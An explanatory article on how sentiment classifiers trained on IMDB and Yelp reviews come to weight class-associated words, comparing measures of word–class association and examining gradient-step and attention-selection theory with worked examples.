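# Learned word importance in sentiment classifiers trained on IMDB and Yelp reviews

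## The review corpora and the ways to measure a word's class association

Binary sentiment classification is the task of deciding whether the writer of a text has a positive or negative opinion of its subject. A classifier is a program that learns to do this from thousands of texts, each labelled with the correct answer. Reviews became the usual material because reviewers give scores, so researchers can get labels without reading the reviews.

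A classifier learns from such texts that "awful" occurs mostly in negative reviews and "wonderful" mostly in positive ones. A word's class association is how much more often it occurs in one class of reviews than in the other. Researchers measure it in at least five ways, and different measures can rank the same two words in opposite orders.

### Where the reviews and their labels come from

In *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) collected the IMDB corpus, which contains 50,000 reviews from the Internet Movie Database, a website where users score films from 1 to 10. They labeled reviews with a score of 4 or less as negative and those with a score of 7 or more as positive, and left out the rest. Half of the reviews are positive and half are negative. Half of the corpus is used for training and half for testing.

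They also took no more than 30 reviews of any one film, and put no film in both halves. They did this because of a flaw they had found in an older collection of 2,000 film reviews. In that collection, 1,299 reviews shared their film with at least one other review, and all the labels agreed for 249 of the 406 films with several reviews. When researchers split the collection at random, about half of the test reviews matched a training review in both film and label. A classifier could score well there by memorising character names. Maas and colleagues argue that separating the films makes such "idiosyncratic word–class associations" less useful. The corpus's documentation, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, makes the same point about terms unique to one film. A model can still learn film-specific words in training, but they don't improve its test score. The precaution does not cover names that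 recur across films, such as those of directors and actors.

On Yelp, customers review restaurants, bars, doctors and other businesses with one to five stars. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built a two-class corpus from about 1.57 million Yelp reviews, with 280,000 training and 19,000 test reviews in each class. They describe the positive class as three and four stars, which is probably a mistake, since *On the rate of convergence of a classifier based on a Transformer encoder* (2021) describes the same corpus as having one and two stars in the negative class and four and five in the positive class.

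Other researchers build their own corpus from Yelp's data, so "Yelp" does not always mean the same texts. In *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) labeled one- and two-star reviews negative and four- and five-star reviews positive, and dropped those with three stars. They also kept only reviews of 1,000 to 1,500 characters, to match the length of IMDB reviews more closely. This filter matters because Yelp reviews are usually shorter than IMDB's. *A Data-driven Neural Network Architecture for Sentiment Analysis* (2020) reports that Yelp reviews range from 1 to 963 words and average 122. IMDB reviews average 239 words.

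Both corpora leave out lukewarm reviews, which are the most likely to mix praise and complaint. The vocabulary of the two classes should differ most in the reviews that remain.

The labels are coarse. IMDB has 50,000 of them for roughly twelve million words, and they don't show which sentence in a review justifies its label. Whole sentences almost never recur across reviews, whereas a word like "worst" recurs constantly, so single words are the easiest pattern for a classifier to learn. Longer reviews also make single words more reliable as a group. In a 200-word review, one misleading "good" (as in "not good") has little effect if twenty other words indicate the correct class.

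Very simple classifiers support this. A bag-of-words model uses which words occur in a text and ignores their order. With a vocabulary of only 5,000 words, Maas and colleagues' bag-of-words model classified 87.8% of the IMDB test reviews correctly. Their best system, which added learned word vectors, reached 88.9%. On Yelp, the bag-of-words model of Zhang and colleagues misclassified 7.76% of reviews. Also counting runs of up to five words reduced the error rate to 4.36%, the lowest for Yelp among all the models they compared, including neural networks. Short phrases therefore removed over two-fifths of the errors, but word counts alone had already classified more than nine in ten reviews correctly.

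### From words to a prediction

A classifier splits a review into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers often clean the text beforehand, but their methods differ. Wu and colleagues removed punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), reduced the remaining words to their stems, and discarded tokens with fewer than 50 occurrences. Maas and colleagues kept stop words because some of them, such as negating words, are relevant to sentiment. They kept "!" and ":-)" for the same reason.

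The commonest bag-of-words classifier is logistic regression. It has one number, a weight, for each token in the vocabulary. To classify a review it multiplies each token's weight by the number of times the token occurs and adds up the results, usually with a constant. Call the sum f. The probability that the review is positive is then

1 / (1 + exp(−f))

which is one half when f is zero and approaches one as f grows.

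Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct labels a low probability. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training consists of many gradient steps, each of which moves the weights a small distance in the direction opposite the gradient.

For logistic regression one can work out the first step by hand. Suppose all weights start at zero. The model then gives every review a probability of one half, so it is equally wrong about all of them and every review pulls equally hard. Each occurrence of a token in a positive review pushes the token's weight up by a fixed amount, and each occurrence in a negative review pushes it down by the same amount. Write c₊ for the token's occurrences in positive reviews and c₋ for those in negative ones. After one step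 the weight is

w = (η / 2R) × (c₊ − c₋)

where η is the step size and R the number of reviews. The model's first estimate of a word is thus a plain difference of counts. Later steps move away from it. Reviews that the model already classifies confidently and correctly pull less, and words that keep company share the work: if "waste" mostly appears beside "worst", neither needs the weight that its own counts would suggest. A learned weight and a class association are therefore related but separate things, the one a property of a trained model and the other a property of the corpus.

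Neural classifiers replace the single weight with an embedding, a vector of learned numbers that represents the token. They combine two vectors into one number using the dot product, which multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The dot product is large and positive when the vectors point the same way.

The attention model that Wu and colleagues analyse takes two dot products for each token. The token's embedding with the output vector v gives its polarity score, whose sign tells which class the token favours. The embedding with the classification vector p gives its attention score, which determines how much the token counts. Both scores are the same in every review. The softmax function then turns the attention scores a₁, a₂, … of the tokens in one review into attention weights, shares that sum to one:

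attention weight of token i = exp(aᵢ) / (exp(a₁) + exp(a₂) + … )

The model's output f is the average of the polarity scores under these weights, and a positive f means a positive review. Shuffling the words would not change f, so the model ignores word order, as a bag-of-words model does.

Attention weights must sum to one, so a token's weight depends on the scores of the other tokens in the review. If one token in a 239-token review has an attention score of 2 and all others have 0, that token gets about 3% of the attention and each of the others gets about 0.4%. It would need a score of about 5.5 to get half. So in long reviews, a model that bases its decision on a few words must give them much higher scores than the rest.

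### Five measures of class association

Let n = c₊ + c₋ be the total number of times a token occurs, and N the number of tokens in the whole corpus. Wu and colleagues define the average signed frequency as

α = (c₊ − c₋) / N

This is the quantity from the first gradient step on a different scale, and it appears in their mathematics for much the same reason. They call a token positive if α is above zero, negative if below, and irrelevant if exactly zero. Few common words in a real corpus will split exactly evenly between the classes, so the sign of α means little without its size.

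The posterior difference has the same numerator but divides by the token's own occurrences:

posterior difference = (c₊ − c₋) / n

The measure runs from −1, for a word found only in negative reviews, to +1, for one found only in positive reviews. A word that occurs ten times gets the same value as one that occurs ten thousand times if the same proportion of their occurrences is in positive reviews. *On the Dynamics of Training Attention Models* (Lu, Mao and Nayak, 2021) uses nearly the same measure, called "topic purity", but drops the sign and counts the sentences that contain a word instead of its occurrences.

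Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares the share of a token's occurrences that fall in a class with the overall share of that class. For the positive class, with p̂ = c₊ / n,

PMI = log(p̂ / share of the positive class)

When the classes are balanced, the denominator is the same for every token, so PMI ranks tokens only by p̂. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) point out in *Competency Problems* that words occurring only once would therefore top a strict ranking. Researchers who use PMI avoid this by setting an arbitrary minimum count.

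All three of these measures start from raw counts, which mislead when one class contains more text than the other. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) compared the words of Democratic and Republican US senators in speeches on abortion. By a plain difference of counts, "the", "of" and "and" came out as Republican words because the Republicans had said more. The same problem can arise in review corpora with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, since the reviews in one class may be longer.

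Dividing each count by the total for its own side fixes that problem but leaves another. In the Senate speeches, the most frequent words still headed both lists, "to" for the Democrats and "the" for the Republicans, because chance variation in a difference of proportions is largest for frequent words. Monroe and colleagues think deleting stop words is the wrong response. It would remove "her", which very likely has political content in a debate on abortion, and move "Senate", which is merely common, up the lists.

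The odds ratio also corrects for the amount of text in each class. If N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of tokens in the positive and the negative reviews,

odds ratio = [c₊ / (N₊ − c₊)] / [c₋ / (N₋ − c₋)]

A value of 1 means no association. For a fairly rare word in classes of equal size, the ratio is close to c₊ / c₋. It is infinite for any word that never occurs in negative reviews, however rare. This is one reason Monroe and colleagues recommend shrinkage, which pulls estimates based on little data towards a prior expectation.

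The z-statistic deals with thin evidence directly. Gardner and colleagues, who hold the contested view that in language understanding every association between a single word and a label is spurious, use it to find such associations:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here p₀ is the share expected if the word were unrelated to the class, which is one half for two balanced classes. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation after n occurrences, so z is the observed deviation as a multiple of that size. It measures the evidence that some association exists, and that evidence can be strong even when the association is weak. When Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a three-class dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, "for" and "to" had the highest z of any words for one of the classes.

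Among 28,000 tested words, some will appear associated with a class by chance, so the significance threshold was set at a very strict level, near z = 5. In a corpus with two balanced classes, a word that occurs only in positive reviews reaches that threshold after 25 occurrences.

The test is less reliable on long reviews because Gardner and colleagues count each appearance of a word separately, and the formula treats those appearances as independent. If one reviewer mentions a character twelve times, the twelve mentions share one label and are closer to one observation than to twelve. For names and other words that cluster within a review, z therefore overstates the evidence.

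### Two words that change places

For two balanced classes, three of these measures divide the same quantity, the signed count c₊ − c₋, by different amounts. Dividing it by N gives the average signed frequency α, dividing by √n gives the z-statistic, and dividing by n gives the posterior difference. The measures therefore differ only in how much they discount a word for being common, with no discount in α, a partial one in z, and a full one in the posterior difference.

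Lu and colleagues' word counts from SST-2, a collection of individual film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, show how much this matters. "Best" occurs in 128 training sentences, 103 of them positive. "Powerful" occurs in 36, all of them positive. The table treats the classes as balanced and each word as occurring once per sentence. It adds two invented words as extremes, one that occurs once and one that occurs 10,000 times in a larger corpus, very slightly more often in the positive class.

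| Word | Positive / total | Signed count | z-statistic | Posterior difference | PMI (natural log) | Odds ratio (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "best" | 103 / 128 | 78 | 6.9 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 4.1 |
| "powerful" | 36 / 36 | 36 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 0.69 | infinite |
| invented, seen once | 1 / 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.69 | infinite |
| invented, very common | 5,350 / 10,000 | 700 | 7.0 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 1.15 |

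"Best" ranks above "powerful" by signed count (78 against 36), and therefore by average signed frequency. It also ranks higher by z-statistic (6.9 against 6.0), but "powerful" ranks higher by posterior difference, PMI and odds ratio. The measures disagree more sharply on the invented words. One that occurs only once ties with "powerful" on purity, and another that barely leans toward either class beats both real words on signed count and z-statistic.

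None of the measures is wrong, but those that reward frequency and those that reward purity measure different things. The word "powerful" in a sentence is stronger evidence of a positive label than "best". But "best" appears three and a half times as often, so a classifier that could use only one of the two words would benefit more from "best". A claim that a model learns the "importance" of words is therefore incomplete until it names the measure. Importance may also depend on the stage of training. In the models of Lu and colleagues, "best" attracted attention early in training and later lost ground to "powerful".

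The proof by Wu and colleagues about the first gradient step uses α, but their plots for IMDB and Yelp have the posterior difference on the horizontal axis because it gives a clearer picture of real data. The two measures agree up to a constant factor in their synthetic data, where all tokens are about equally frequent, but not in real reviews. The cut-off of 50 occurrences removes the worst of the noise, although chance alone still typically moves the posterior difference by about 0.14 for a word that occurs exactly 50 times. If the counts of "best" and "powerful" were multiplied by ten, so that both words cleared the cut-off, "powerful" would be well to the right of "best" on such a plot, even though "best" would get an update more than twice as large in the first training step, according to the formula in the proof.

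## Theory: how gradient training writes class association into word embeddings

The difference of counts that sets a word's first weight in logistic regression also appears in the embeddings of a neural classifier. Wu and colleagues prove in Lemma 4.1 that, after one gradient step in their one-layer attention model, this difference appears along a single direction, the output vector v.

### The first gradient step

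A token with embedding e has polarity score e·v, and the model's output f is the weighted average of these scores. Wu and colleagues give every review the same length, T tokens. They keep v fixed, with length one, and train the embeddings and the classification vector p. The embeddings and p start as random vectors whose d entries have variance 1/d, so each has a length close to one.

Write y for a review's label, +1 or −1, and g for the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Let Q be the total attention weight of the token in a review, which is zero if the token doesn't occur there. One gradient step then changes the token's embedding as follows:

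change in e = η × average over reviews of { y × g × Q × [ v + (e·v − f) p ] }

The square bracket has two parts because an embedding affects the prediction in two ways. Moving it along v changes the token's polarity score. Moving it along p changes the token's attention score, which affects the prediction only if the token's polarity score differs from the review's average f.

At random initialization, most of these quantities can be approximated. Two independent random unit vectors in d dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√d, so they are nearly perpendicular when d is large. All attention scores are therefore close to zero, and the softmax gives every token a weight of about 1/T. All polarity scores are also close to zero, so f is close to zero, the model gives every review a probability of about one half, and g is about ½. For the same reason, e·v − f is small, so the part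 along p nearly vanishes.

What remains is simple counting. A token that occurs c times in a review has Q ≈ c/T there. With R reviews,

change in e ≈ (η / R) × (sum over reviews of y × ½ × c/T) × v = (η/2) × (c₊ − c₋) / (RT) × v

RT is the number of tokens in the corpus, so the fraction is the average signed frequency α. The lemma states the result with its error:

new e = old e + (η/2) α v + error, where the error's length is at most 11 η d^(−1/4)

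Because v has length one, the token's polarity score changes by about (η/2)α. This differs from the logistic regression result only by a division by T, since this model averages over a review's tokens and logistic regression sums them. Real reviews differ in length, so the same derivation weights each occurrence in inverse proportion to its review's length. A "terrible" in a 50-word review would move the embedding four times as far as one in a 200-word review.

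In the proof, "close to zero" means at most d^(−1/4). With probability at least 1 − δ, every relevant dot product meets this bound, provided that d is at least 256 and at least (2 log(V²/δ))², where V is the vocabulary size. The attention weights are then within 4d^(−1/4)/T of 1/T, f is within 2d^(−1/4) of zero, and g is within d^(−1/4) of one half. The error bound combines these deviations. For a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and a probability of 99%, d must be at least about 2,100.

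The lemma makes no assumption about which words occur in which reviews, so it applies to both real text and artificial data. It also shows that p changes by no more than the error bound. The first training step therefore encodes class association in the polarity scores but gives the attention scores no comparable signal. Attention comes to favour the same words later in training, which requires a separate argument.

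### What the bound guarantees at real sizes

For a word that makes up 0.1% of all tokens and occurs only in positive reviews (α = 0.001), the lemma gives a signal of length 0.0005η and an error of up to 11 η d^(−1/4). Very few sentiment words are that common. The step size η cancels, so the error bound is smaller than the signal only if d^(1/4) exceeds 22,000, or d exceeds about 2 × 10¹⁷. Embeddings in practice have between a hundred and several thousand entries. With d = 1,024, the error bound is almost 4,000 times the signal.

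Part of this gap arises because the published bound drops a factor. Every error term in the proof for an embedding is a sum over the token's own occurrences, so each contains the token's share of the corpus as a factor. The signal contains it too, since α is that share multiplied by the token's posterior difference. Keeping the factor on both sides makes it cancel, so the comparison no longer depends on how rare the word is. For a word found only in positive reviews, d must then exceed 22⁴, about 230,000. For a word with a posterior difference of 0.61, like "best" in the film-review sentences of SST-2, d must exceed about 1.7 million. These thresholds are far lower than 10¹⁷ but still well beyond any ordinary model.

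The rest of the gap comes from using worst-case values. The proof allows every dot product to be as large as d^(−1/4), which is 0.18 for d = 1,024, while the typical size is 1/√d, or 0.03. With typical values, the neglected terms are only a few percent of the signal. This rough estimate suggests that the formula is much more accurate than the proof guarantees. The lemma explains the direction in which the embeddings start to move, but only experiments can show whether real models of ordinary size behave this way.

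In their conference slides, Wu and colleagues give the polarity score after one step as about ηα/2, but this is only the change in the score. The score also includes its random starting value, which for d = 1,024 is typically 0.03 in either direction. A word with α = 0.001 needs a step size of about 60 for the first step to change the score by that much. With smaller steps, the effect of the counts becomes visible only after many updates in the same direction, so the behaviour of later steps matters.

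### Beyond the first step

Five years earlier, Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, had analysed how polarity scores change throughout training. Their model is the same except that they divide the attention scores by a scaling factor λ and train the output vector v as well. They used gradient flow, the idealisation in which the steps become infinitely small and training turns into a smooth movement. In the notation used here, the polarity score of a token changes at the rate

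(A + B + C) / R

with

A = (p·v / λ) × sum of y g q (e·v − f)

B = |v|² × sum of y g q

C = sum over every token in every review of y g q (e·e′)

The sums in A and B run over the token's own occurrences, q is the attention weight of one occurrence, and e′ in C is the embedding of the other token.

B carries the class association. It is a signed count in which an occurrence counts for more if the model attends to it and is still wrong about the review. At the random start (g = ½, q = 1/T, |v| = 1), B/R equals α/2, which is exactly the signal in Wu and colleagues' lemma. The average signed frequency therefore gives the initial value of B/R, which then changes as the model's errors and attention change.

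C arises because training also moves v toward the embeddings of tokens in positive reviews and away from those of tokens in negative ones. A token's polarity score therefore rises if its embedding resembles those of positive tokens. With Wu and colleagues' random initialization, a token's embedding resembles almost no others. The token's own occurrences then contribute about as much to C as to B, which would roughly double the first change in its polarity score, and chance similarities to other words would add some noise.

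Sun and Lu conclude that polarity scores likely rise for positive tokens, fall for negative tokens and stay near zero for neutral ones. They reach this conclusion under several assumptions:

- Every token belongs to one of three types. Positive tokens occur frequently, and only in positive reviews; negative tokens do the same in negative reviews; neutral tokens occur evenly in both.
- The corpus is balanced and symmetric, so that swapping all the labels would give the same corpus again with the words renamed.
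- The quantity p·v/λ is small, which makes A negligible. A suitably large λ achieves this.
- Embeddings of tokens from the same class have positive dot products, and those from opposite classes have negative ones.

The last assumption is the weakest step. Sun and Lu argue that such an arrangement is desirable near a local minimum of the loss, then use it to infer which way the scores move as training approaches that minimum. This account is coherent but doesn't prove that training gets there, and their wording ("likely") reflects that.

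Even without these assumptions, every term in B is positive throughout training for a word that occurs only in positive reviews, whatever the rest of the corpus looks like. Most words in real reviews occur in both classes. Their occurrences push in opposite directions, and the balance shifts as the model gets some reviews right sooner than others. "Best", with about four-fifths of its occurrences in positive sentences, fits none of the three types in Sun and Lu's analysis. For their experiments, they loosened the definition and counted a token as positive if its posterior difference was above 0.5 and it occurred more than five times in positive texts, which would include "best".

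How long the simple counts remain a good description is a question that Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, answer for a related case. They study transformers, the attention-based networks behind current language models, trained to predict the next token of a text. After s steps, the matrix that turns the model's internal state into predictions is close to sη times a table of corpus statistics. The table's entry for tokens i and j is

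share of i in the corpus × (probability that j follows i − 1/V)

With two classes instead of V possible next tokens, the expression becomes the token's share of the corpus times (p̂ − ½), where p̂ is the fraction of its occurrences in positive reviews. This is again α/2. The first gradient combines frequency and purity in this way when a model starts with no preference among the possible answers, so the combination has little to do with sentiment.

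The approximation holds for a number of steps on the order of 1/η, but the constants are small. The theorem also requires a step size of at least 1/T, so it covers at most nine steps for texts of 239 tokens, the average length of an IMDB review. Im and colleagues report that the learned weights in their experiments continued to match the formulas beyond the early stage.

### From single words to combinations

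Counts of single words cannot distinguish "good" in a review that contains "not" from "good" in one that doesn't. *Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) analyses when combinations of words enter the embeddings. It describes each token by a series of statistics called signatures. The zeroth-order label signature is the distribution of labels given that the token occurs, which in a review corpus would be the share of the token's occurrences in each class. The first-order signature adds one other token from the same text, the second-order signature adds two, and so on. The first-order signature of "good" would include how often it occurs with "not" in a negative review.

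The paper's basic model adds up the embeddings of a text's L tokens, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the sum, and predicts a label from the result. A polynomial of degree K approximates the nonlinear function. Raising a sum of embeddings to a power produces products of several embeddings, and each product brings in the joint statistics of its words. The first theorem uses this to split the label-dependent part of the gradient into one term for each order of signature, from zero up to L − 1 or K − 1, whichever is smaller. Every term is multiplied by the token's share of the corpus.

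With two classes, the zeroth-order term is proportional to α. Its first part is the sum of the output layer's two class vectors, each weighted by the share of the token's occurrences in that class. From this we subtract the average of the two vectors, which is the prediction of a model that gives each class a probability of one half. The result is half the posterior difference times the difference between the class vectors. Multiplying by the token's share of the corpus gives α/2 along the direction that separates the classes. This is the same update as in Lemma 4.1, apart from constant factors that depend on the architecture.

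The analysis also shows that single-word association dominates the beginning of training. A term of order m contains at least m more embedding factors than the leading zeroth-order term, and these factors start small. If the initial entries have a standard deviation of d^(−γ), with γ above ½, the order-m term is smaller than the zeroth-order term by a factor of about d^(−mγ). With d = 128 and γ = 0.8, the first-order term begins at about 2% of the zeroth-order term, ignoring constants. Wu and colleagues' starting values correspond to γ = ½, just outside the range the proof covers.

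According to a second proposition, late in training, once the embeddings have become large, all orders contribute on the same scale, and the highest order contributes most. Yao and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the embeddings grow large enough. They also need the polynomial's degree to be large compared with the length of the text, which is a strange condition for a 200-word review. This result is therefore much less firm than the one for the start of training.

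Most of the experiments use arithmetic, where one can compute every signature exactly. When a small network learned to add two numbers from 1 to 40, the similarities among its number embeddings at first matched the zeroth-order signatures almost perfectly. Later that match weakened, and first-order signatures described the embeddings better.

Yao and colleagues ran a sharper test with modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder when the sum is divided by a modulus. With numbers from 1 to 20 and a modulus that divides 20, each number on its own is followed by every answer equally often, so the zeroth-order signatures contain no useful information. In these cases the network needed thousands of passes through the data to reach 95% training accuracy, compared with typically a few hundred for the other moduli they tried.

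They also trained a language model with 0.7 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens and tracked the embeddings of the 200 most frequent tokens. The embeddings' agreement with the simplest statistic, which token tends to come next, rose quickly, peaked early in training, and then fell to a stable level above zero.

None of these models classified reviews, but sentiment should still be well suited to early learning because single words carry so much of it. Models would learn combinations such as "not good" later, if their architecture can represent them at all. The one-layer model of Wu and colleagues can represent them only through the effect of "not" on how much attention the other words get, and it cannot reverse the polarity of "good".

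Yao and colleagues extend the decomposition to attention, where the zeroth-order term is multiplied by the average attention the token receives. In a test with one informative token among seven uninformative ones, attention to the uninformative tokens soon fell to almost zero, and their embeddings hardly changed after that. Attention can therefore stop training from changing a word's embedding before the word's statistics are fully written into it.

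The main analysis covers label signatures but leaves out co-occurrence signatures, which matter a great deal for reviews. These record the words that a token appears with, regardless of the label, and they enter the gradient through the model's own predictions. Yao and colleagues set them aside because in many tasks like theirs the other tokens are independent of the token in question. Words in reviews are not independent, and even a very small corpus is enough to show the consequences.

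### A word's association given the other words

Consider six reviews, three of them positive and three negative:

- positive: {great, matinee}, {great, matinee}, {great}
- negative: {bad}, {bad}, {bad, matinee}

"Matinee" occurs twice in positive reviews and once in a negative one, so it has a positive class association, with a posterior difference of ⅓. But it adds no information about the class beyond what the other words give, because every review with "great" is positive and every review with "bad" is negative.

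If a linear bag-of-words model is trained on these reviews with no constant and all weights starting at zero, the first gradient step sets each word's weight to (η/12) × (c₊ − c₋), where c₊ − c₋ is the word's signed count. "Great" gets η/4, "bad" gets −η/4, and "matinee" gets η/12. As the theory predicts, "matinee" has a third of the weight of "great" because its signed count is a third as large.

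Wu and colleagues cite an earlier result about where training leads. If some set of weights classifies every training review correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss makes the weights grow without limit, while their direction approaches that of the max-margin solution. The max-margin solution is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every positive review a score of at least 1 and every negative review a score of −1 or less. In this example, the review {great} forces the weight of "great" to be at least 1, and {bad} forces the weight of "bad" to be −1 or less. Those two weights are enough to meet the conditions for all six reviews. Any weight on "matinee" would only add to the sum of squares, so the max-margin solution gives it a weight of zero.

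The approach to this solution is slow. With η = 1, the weights develop approximately as follows:

| Steps | "great" | "bad" | "matinee" | "matinee" relative to "great" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.08 | 33% |
| 30 | 2.4 | −2.7 | 0.4 | 18% |
| 3,000 | 7.0 | −7.5 | 0.6 | 9% |
| limit | grows without bound | falls without bound | 0.69 | 0% |

The weight of "matinee" levels off at ln 2, about 0.69, while the other two weights keep growing, so its share of the decision shrinks toward zero.

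In a linear model, a word's weight stops changing when the predicted probabilities of a positive label, summed over the reviews that contain the word, equal the number of those reviews that are positive. "Matinee" appears in three reviews, two of them positive. At the start, the model predicts one half for each review, a total of 1.5, so training raises the word's weight. Once "great" and "bad" have large weights, the total is almost exactly two, and training barely changes the weight of "matinee" any further.

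The first training step therefore records each word's association with the class on its own, while longer training can give less weight to a word whose association other words already account for. The difference is the same as that between a simple correlation and a coefficient in a multiple regression. All the measures of class association in the previous section, including α and the posterior difference, consider each word on its own, as a simple correlation does.

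A redundant word doesn't always end up with a weight of zero. If "great" and "superb" occurred in exactly the same reviews, the max-margin solution would give them equal weights, since two weights of one half have a smaller sum of squares than a one and a zero. "Matinee" loses its weight because it also appears in a negative review and the other words are enough to separate the classes without it. Names and topics in a real corpus vary in both respects, so one cannot tell from a word's counts alone how much of its early weight will remain.

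The example carries over at least partly to the attention model. If attention stayed uniform and v stayed fixed, each polarity score would develop exactly as a word's weight does in a linear model that averages over the words of a review. The max-margin solution of that model for these six reviews also gives "matinee" zero. Real training also changes the attention weights, and it usually ends long before the limit. Sun and Lu, for instance, kept the version of each model that was most accurate on a separate set of development texts. The polarity scores measured in trained models therefore lie somewhere between the two ends of the table, and they can correlate strongly with the posterior difference even if individual words are discounted considerably.

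## Theory: how attention comes to select class-associated words

After one gradient step, the polarity scores reflect class association, but the model still spreads its attention almost evenly over each review. For attention to favour "awful" over "film", the classification vector p has to turn towards the embedding of "awful". Training can turn p in that direction only once the two words have different polarity scores.

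### Why the classification vector lags behind

In the model of Wu and colleagues, one gradient step changes p as follows:

change in p = η × average over reviews of { y × g × sum over tokens of q (e·v − f) e }

Here y, g and f mean the same as in the embedding update, and q is a token's attention weight. Each token adds to p its own embedding multiplied by the difference between its polarity score and the average. If all the tokens in a review have the same polarity score, that review leaves p unchanged.

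At initialization these gaps are small and random, so p barely moves. Once the first step has added about (η/2)α to each polarity score, the gaps reflect class. In a positive review, p then moves towards the embeddings of tokens with above-average polarity. In a negative review y is −1, so p moves towards the embeddings of tokens with below-average polarity. Words of both classes therefore gain attention, mainly from reviews of their own class.

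A rough calculation gives the size of the gain. Suppose that attention is still uniform, that embeddings are nearly perpendicular, that the model is about equally wrong on all reviews, and that its output is +F for positive reviews and −F for negative ones. If the two classes mirror each other, the attention score of a token with polarity score s then changes in proportion to

(c₊ − c₋) × s − n × F

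Per occurrence, this estimate is the posterior difference times s, minus F. Since s is proportional to α, the first term is positive for both positive and negative words. Neutral words have only the second term, so they lose attention. The estimate also combines the signed count, which rewards frequency, with the posterior difference, which rewards purity. For the SST-2 counts, their product is 48 for "best" and 36 for "powerful", so "best" should gain attention faster at first, as it did in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

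### Training p to convergence

To see where this leads, Wu and colleagues freeze the embeddings after the first step and train p alone by gradient flow. They say that p selects the token with the highest attention score in a review, or all such tokens if several tie.

Their Theorem 4.3 rests on an assumption about the texts: every review contains exactly one token that is fully class-pure, meaning that it occurs in reviews of one class only, and all its other tokens have α exactly zero. With R reviews of T tokens each, the theorem also requires a first step of size η ≥ 4R²T² and a very large d. With high probability over the random start, the length of p then grows without bound:

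|p| → ∞

If the direction p/|p| also converges, its limit has two properties:

1. It selects the class-pure token in every review.
2. It is the max-margin direction for its selection, that is, the direction of the shortest vector p for which p·(e − e′) ≥ 1 whenever p selects e and not e′ in the same review.

Lemma 4.2 shows that each selection has only one such shortest vector. The theorem describes every limit the direction could have, but it does not prove that the direction converges. Unlike an earlier convergence result by Tarzanagh and colleagues (2023), it does not assume that training starts near a solution.

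If the vocabulary is smaller than d, some direction raises the attention score of one class-pure token without changing the others. Moving p in that direction always lowers the loss slightly, because softmax never gives a token all of the attention. The loss therefore has no stationary point at any finite p, so p grows forever.

The argument for selection depends on a first step so large that a class-pure token seen only once in the corpus already produces a confident, correct output under uniform attention. The total loss is then below 1/(2R) before p has been trained. If training p later moved attention off the class-pure token in some review, the output for that review would fall to about zero, and its loss alone would exceed 1/(2R). Gradient flow cannot increase the loss, so this never happens. In the setting of the theorem, the model therefore classifies every training review correctly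 before attention selects the informative words, and the selection only makes it more confident.

### An example with two reviews

Take one positive review, {great, film}, and one negative review, {awful, film}. "Great" has α = ¼, "awful" has α = −¼ and "film" has zero, so the assumption holds. The smallest permitted step size is 64. It adds 8v to the embedding of "great" and subtracts 8v from that of "awful". If the initial embeddings have length one and are exactly perpendicular to each other and to v, three candidates for p compare as follows:

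| Candidate for p | Score of "great" | Score of "awful" | Score of "film" | Squared length of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sum of the initial embeddings of "great" and "awful" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| max-margin, selecting only "great" and "awful" | ⅓ | ⅓ | −⅔ | 0.67 |
| max-margin, with "film" tied with "great" | −⅓ | ⅔ | −⅓ | 0.17 |

The vectors in the top two rows both score each class-pure word one point above "film". The max-margin vector does this with a third of the other's squared length because it also lowers the score of "film", which widens the gap in both reviews. Multiplying the max-margin vector by six increases the gap to 6 points and gives the class-pure word 99.8% of the attention.

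### Whether irrelevant words drop out

Theorem 4.3 allows ties, so an irrelevant word could keep as much attention as the class-pure one. Lemma 4.4 excludes the extreme case in which p selects every token in every review. Such a vector gives all the tokens in a review the same score. Adding it to p changes no attention weights, so training never moves p in that direction.

Wu and colleagues infer that if the vocabulary has only one irrelevant token, p selects only class-pure tokens. The lemma does not strictly imply this, because "film" could tie with "great" in the positive review and lose to "awful" in the negative one, as in the bottom row of the table.

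Lemma 4.5 gives a condition under which no irrelevant token is selected. If the max-margin vector that selects only class-pure tokens is shorter, by a fixed proportion, than the max-margin vector of every other selection, and d is large enough, then any limit of the direction of p must be the one that selects only class-pure tokens. Wu and colleagues expect the length condition to hold when, for example, all class-pure tokens have the same α.

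The two-review example casts doubt on that expectation. "Great" and "awful" are equally strong, but the vector that makes "film" tie with "great" is the shorter one, with a squared length of 0.17 against 0.67. It is short because the first step gave "awful" a large component along −v, so even a small p is enough. Lemma 4.5 therefore does not apply.

The lemma's conclusion still holds here, as following the gradient flow directly shows. The review with the smaller gap between its two words contributes more to the gradient, so the gaps even out and p approaches the middle row. The lemma's condition is sufficient but probably much stricter than necessary.

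### How far the assumptions are from real reviews

A 239-token review would satisfy the assumption only if 238 of its tokens each appeared equally often in both classes across the corpus. A positive review that contains both "great" and "superb" violates it if both words are class-pure, and so does a positive review that contains "bad". A review that contains "best" also violates it, because "best" is neither class-pure nor irrelevant.

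The theorem also requires a d far larger than the 2,048 that Wu and colleagues used in their experiments. It needs d ≥ (88η² + 111η + 2)⁸, which is about 3 × 10⁴⁴ for two reviews of two tokens, with η = 64, and about 10²⁴² for the 25,000 IMDB training reviews at 239 tokens each.

These numbers come from worst-case bounds, and the two-review example behaves as the theorem describes with only four perpendicular directions, so the size of d is probably the less serious problem. The assumption about the texts matters more because it removes the competition between words of different purity and frequency. Other researchers have reached similar conclusions using different methods, and some of them address this competition.

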